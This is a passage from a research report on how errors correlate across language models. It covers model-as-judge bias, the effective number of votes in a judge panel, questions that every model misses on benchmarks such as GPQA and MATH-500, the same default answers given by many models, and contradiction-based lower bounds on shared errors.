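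Goel, Strüber and colleagues reached the same conclusion about capability in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their measure corrects for chance with the same formula as Singh and colleagues' agreement scores. They define chance agreement as how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. For the two models in the example, it is 0.64 + 0.04 ÷ 3, or 65.3%. They actually agree on 79.2% of questions, so their similarity is (0.792 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or 0.40. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options count as fairly similar.

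Mistakes in the answer keys could partly explain why more capable models share more of their errors. If 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong official answer, two models that give the right answer to all 20 will be counted as sharing an error on each one. Those 20 questions make up 5% of the total for a model with 400 counted errors, but 40% for a model with 50.

Shared errors also distort grading when a model grades answers without an answer key. Kim and colleagues found that such a judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. In Goel and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for the larger Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%.

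Ding checked for shared errors between GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. The number of shared errors expected by chance accounts for how often each model chooses each answer letter.

| Claude model | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 4.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 5.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 3.2 |

The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer as each Claude model on 22 to 29 of the questions (48% to 63%). When it agreed with Haiku or Sonnet, the shared answer was therefore wrong at least a third of the time. Each model's samples also mostly agreed with each other on these shared errors, so combining self-agreement with agreement between developers would not have removed them. However, the numbers are small, and some of the official answers may be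 wrong.

### Nine judges and fifteen models

Larger panels should help if their members add new information. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on examples from ChaosNLI, which has a hundred human labels per example. On 1,000 MNLI examples, each with three possible labels, the models were unanimous 319 times and right in 290 of those (91%). If the models' errors had been independent, a unanimous answer would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

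All nine models were wrong on 51 examples. They all gave the same wrong label on 29 of these and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22. If each model had picked one of the two wrong labels at random, all nine would almost never have matched.

Kohli summarizes the panel with a formula from survey research for the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

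Nine judges with an average error correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 ÷ 0.391, or 2.6. The formula describes how much an average of votes varies, but here it also gives a good approximation of how strong the evidence from a unanimous vote was. Two independent judges with the panel's average accuracy of 68%, and with errors split evenly between the two wrong labels, would be right about 90% of the time when they agreed.

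The label counted as right here is people's majority answer, so disputed examples could account for some of the shared errors. They explain only a small part of the result, because the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes on the 179 examples where at least 80% of people agreed, compared with 2.2 on the whole set. Asking the models to reason before answering reduced the whole-set figure to 1.9.

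On the MNLI examples in ChaosNLI, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On the other two ChaosNLI tasks, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Giving more weight to accurate judges hardly helped.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with fifteen models and 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

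The majority answer was more accurate than eleven of the fifteen models and beat the average accuracy of 74.6% by almost ten points, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. A user who already knows which model is best should use that one, but finding out requires testing the models on questions with known answers. Without such questions, the majority answer is a safer choice than a model picked at random.

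All fifteen models failed the same five questions, but some of these were poor tests of the models' knowledge. One depended on the text of an official resolution that the prompt did not include, and Manrique and colleagues call another ambiguous.

### What pairs of models cannot reveal

Chen studied the questions that every model gets wrong, because they limit any method that returns one of the models' own answers. On 330 problems from MATH-500, all 67 models failed on 17, or 5.2%. So no vote or system for choosing which model to ask could have been right on more than 94.8% of the problems. The best single model was right on 83.6%.

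Error correlations between pairs of models do not determine this limit. Consider two sets of four questions, each answered by three models:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | No model fails | All three fail |
| Question 2 | A and B fail | Only A fails |
| Question 3 | A and C fail | Only B fails |
| Question 4 | B and C fail | Only C fails |

In both sets, each model fails on two questions and each pair of models fails together on one, so the errors of any two models are uncorrelated. But all three models fail together on one question in the second set and on none in the first.

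On MATH-500, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of the problems, less than half the actual share. The gap grew with the number of models. All the models seem to fail some problems for a common reason that the pairwise correlations understate. However, 17 problems are too few to measure the gap precisely, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

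### Why mathematics and multiple-choice science differ

Models can all be wrong without giving the same wrong answer. If ten models guess at random on a question with four options, there is only a 6% chance that they will all be wrong (0.75¹⁰). If they have to write an answer instead, they will almost certainly all be wrong, but their wrong guesses are less likely to match because there are more possible answers, as with Lewis's false witnesses.

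Chen tested the first effect by giving models the same 79 GPQA questions with and without the multiple-choice options. Almost no question was missed by every model when the options were included, but without them all the models missed the same ten (12.7%), and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Since the questions were the same, the change came from the format. Five language models graded the written answers and mostly agreed with each other.

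The options therefore hide cases where none of the models can work out the answer, because in a large group at least one usually picks the right option anyway. They also make it easier for models to agree on an error, since several can pick the same plausible wrong option. On an AIME problem, two models are unlikely to reach the same wrong number unless they make the same mistake in their reasoning. Althoubi's results for single models fit this, since wrong answers matched much less often on AIME than on GPQA.

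Liu's figures for agreement between models are less clear-cut. The table shows how often the four models' most common answer was wrong and how often all four gave the same wrong answer.

| Questions | Consensus wrong | All four gave the same wrong answer | Share of wrong answers that were unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| MATH-500 | 4.4% | 0.4% | 9% |
| OlympiadBench | 26.6% | 4.0% | 15% |
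| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 2.7% | 1.4% | 52% |
| GPQA | 63.1% | 3.0% | 5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.2% | 14.3% | 26% |

The results on AIME and MMLU-Pro fit the explanation. But unanimous errors were more common on olympiad mathematics than on GPQA, and about half of the few errors on grade-school problems were unanimous. None of the 26 wrong answers on AIME were unanimous, but we would expect only about one at GPQA's rate of 5%, so this is weak evidence of a difference.

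The GPQA and MMLU-Pro figures are also doubtful. Liu describes GPQA as multiple choice, but the shared errors the paper lists are written answers, so the models may not have chosen from the options. On MMLU-Pro, the four models' consensus was right 46% of the time, while Chen found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the four, was right on 85% of a sample. If the grading marked right answers as wrong, it would have counted some correct unanimous answers as shared errors.

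Liu inspected the six GPQA questions on which all four models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. Two of the answers were correct but in a format that the grader did not accept. On a third question, the models gave the energy per mole, whereas the official answer gave it per gram. A clearer error was on a physics problem about a particle accelerator, where the models all calculated 2,500 revolutions and the official answer was 3,536. They probably made the same mistaken assumption, because separate slips in arithmetic would not produce the same wrong number four times.

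The four models were unanimous on only about 26 GPQA questions, and were right on 20 of them (77%), or 22 (85%) after correcting the two grading mistakes. On MATH-500, they were unanimous on 85% of the problems and right on 99.5% of those. Much of this difference arises because the models made so few mistakes on MATH-500 that they had few chances to agree on a wrong answer.

Models that all get a multiple-choice question wrong may still choose different wrong answers. The 2024 study *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* examined 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 models in the study had missed. If the models had chosen randomly among the nine wrong options, the most popular one would have received about 23% of the votes. Its actual share varied across questions, spread fairly evenly from 23% to 100%, so some questions had one dominant wrong answer and others did not.

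### Agreement where no answer is correct

Models can give the same answer even when many answers are possible. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 language models from more than twenty developers to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as trees or tools, and also to "pick a word". Each model answered each prompt eight times. Any tree is a valid answer to "Name a tree", so there is no single correct answer.

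The models still agreed, with "oak" making up 95% of the answers for trees and "hammer" 95% of those for tools. For 28 of the 96 prompts, a single answer made up at least 80% of the responses. When the models could pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time, so two random answers to that prompt would both be "serendipity" about 21% of the time. If the models had instead picked uniformly at random from just the 122 different words they gave, two answers would match less than 1% of the time.

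These answers are not simply the most common words. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but the models named it only 4 times in 828 answers about vegetables. Models from the major developers were slightly more uniform than the rest, so small or unusual models did not cause the pattern either. For some open models, Parikh could test saved copies from different stages of training. Most of the shift toward the shared answers in these models came when developers trained them on example responses.

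Models that didn't give the most common answer also tended to agree with each other. Of the condiment answers that weren't "ketchup", 91% were "mustard". The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that Parikh could compare.

The census shows that models from many developers can have the same default answer without any evidence favoring it. If someone asked 105 models which tree a stranger was thinking of, near-unanimity on "oak" would mostly reflect that default. Picking a tree differs from answering a factual question, so the census does not measure how often models share factual errors.

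### Mixing model families

The evidence suggests that choosing models from different developers makes their errors only a little less correlated. Liu found an average error correlation of 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between different Qwen models and 0.47 between models from different developers. Most of the reduction came from using a second model, even one from the same developer. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers.

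Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models from five families, mainly using probes that read each model's activations and classify claims as true or false. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

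The joint error formula from the beginning of the report explains why. If two probes each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16 = 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each probe's error rate from 20% to 17% lowers it to 8.0%. A small loss of accuracy can therefore cancel the benefit of pairing probes that are more different.

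Two of the five families in the study contained only one model, so those two models appeared only in mixed pairs, where the models come from different families. They were also less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, mixed pairs still had a lower error correlation than same-family pairs, but their rate of shared errors was at most about one percentage point lower. That rate varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a particular pair on labeled claims is more useful than choosing by family.

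### Shared contradictions as a lower limit

A user can prove that two models share some errors without knowing which claims are true. If both models accept the same two incompatible claims, they have both accepted the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues extend the single-model contradiction check to pairs of models in this way, and they call the rate of such shared contradictions the consistency floor, because the true rate of shared errors cannot be lower.

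In the report's opening example of 100 pairs of claims, contradictions revealed six of the ten errors that two models shared. The table adds invented figures for the other 90 pairs.

| What the two models did | Pairs | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Both accepted both claims | 6 | Yes |
| Both accepted only the false claim | 4 | Yes |
| Both accepted only the true claim | 74 | No |
| Accepted no claim in common | 16 | No |

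A user without an answer key can't tell the second and third rows apart, and sees only six shared contradictions and 78 pairs in which the models agree on a single claim. The models therefore share at least 6 errors, and as many as 84 if they are wrong every time they agree. Gorbett and colleagues prove that this range can't be narrowed without further assumptions. In this example, the models accepted a false claim together in 10 of the 84 pairs where they agreed on something, or 12%, and the contradictions alone establish a minimum of 7%.

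On three real datasets, covering reading comprehension, logical inference and film reviews, the corresponding rates for the models' own answers were 8% to 37%. Contradictions guaranteed rates of 2% to 11%. These figures are corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, which would otherwise produce many more contradictions.

The limit becomes less useful as models become more consistent. The probes were trained on both claims in each pair, so they seldom contradicted themselves. On the same three datasets, their contradictions revealed only 5% to 39% of their shared errors.

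Finding where two models contradict each other also doesn't show which of their agreements are wrong. To find these shared errors, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on both models' activations for claims that both probes accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets, depending on the kind of probe. A detector that used only the better model did slightly better, so comparing the two models added nothing to the signs of shared error already present in one model's activations.
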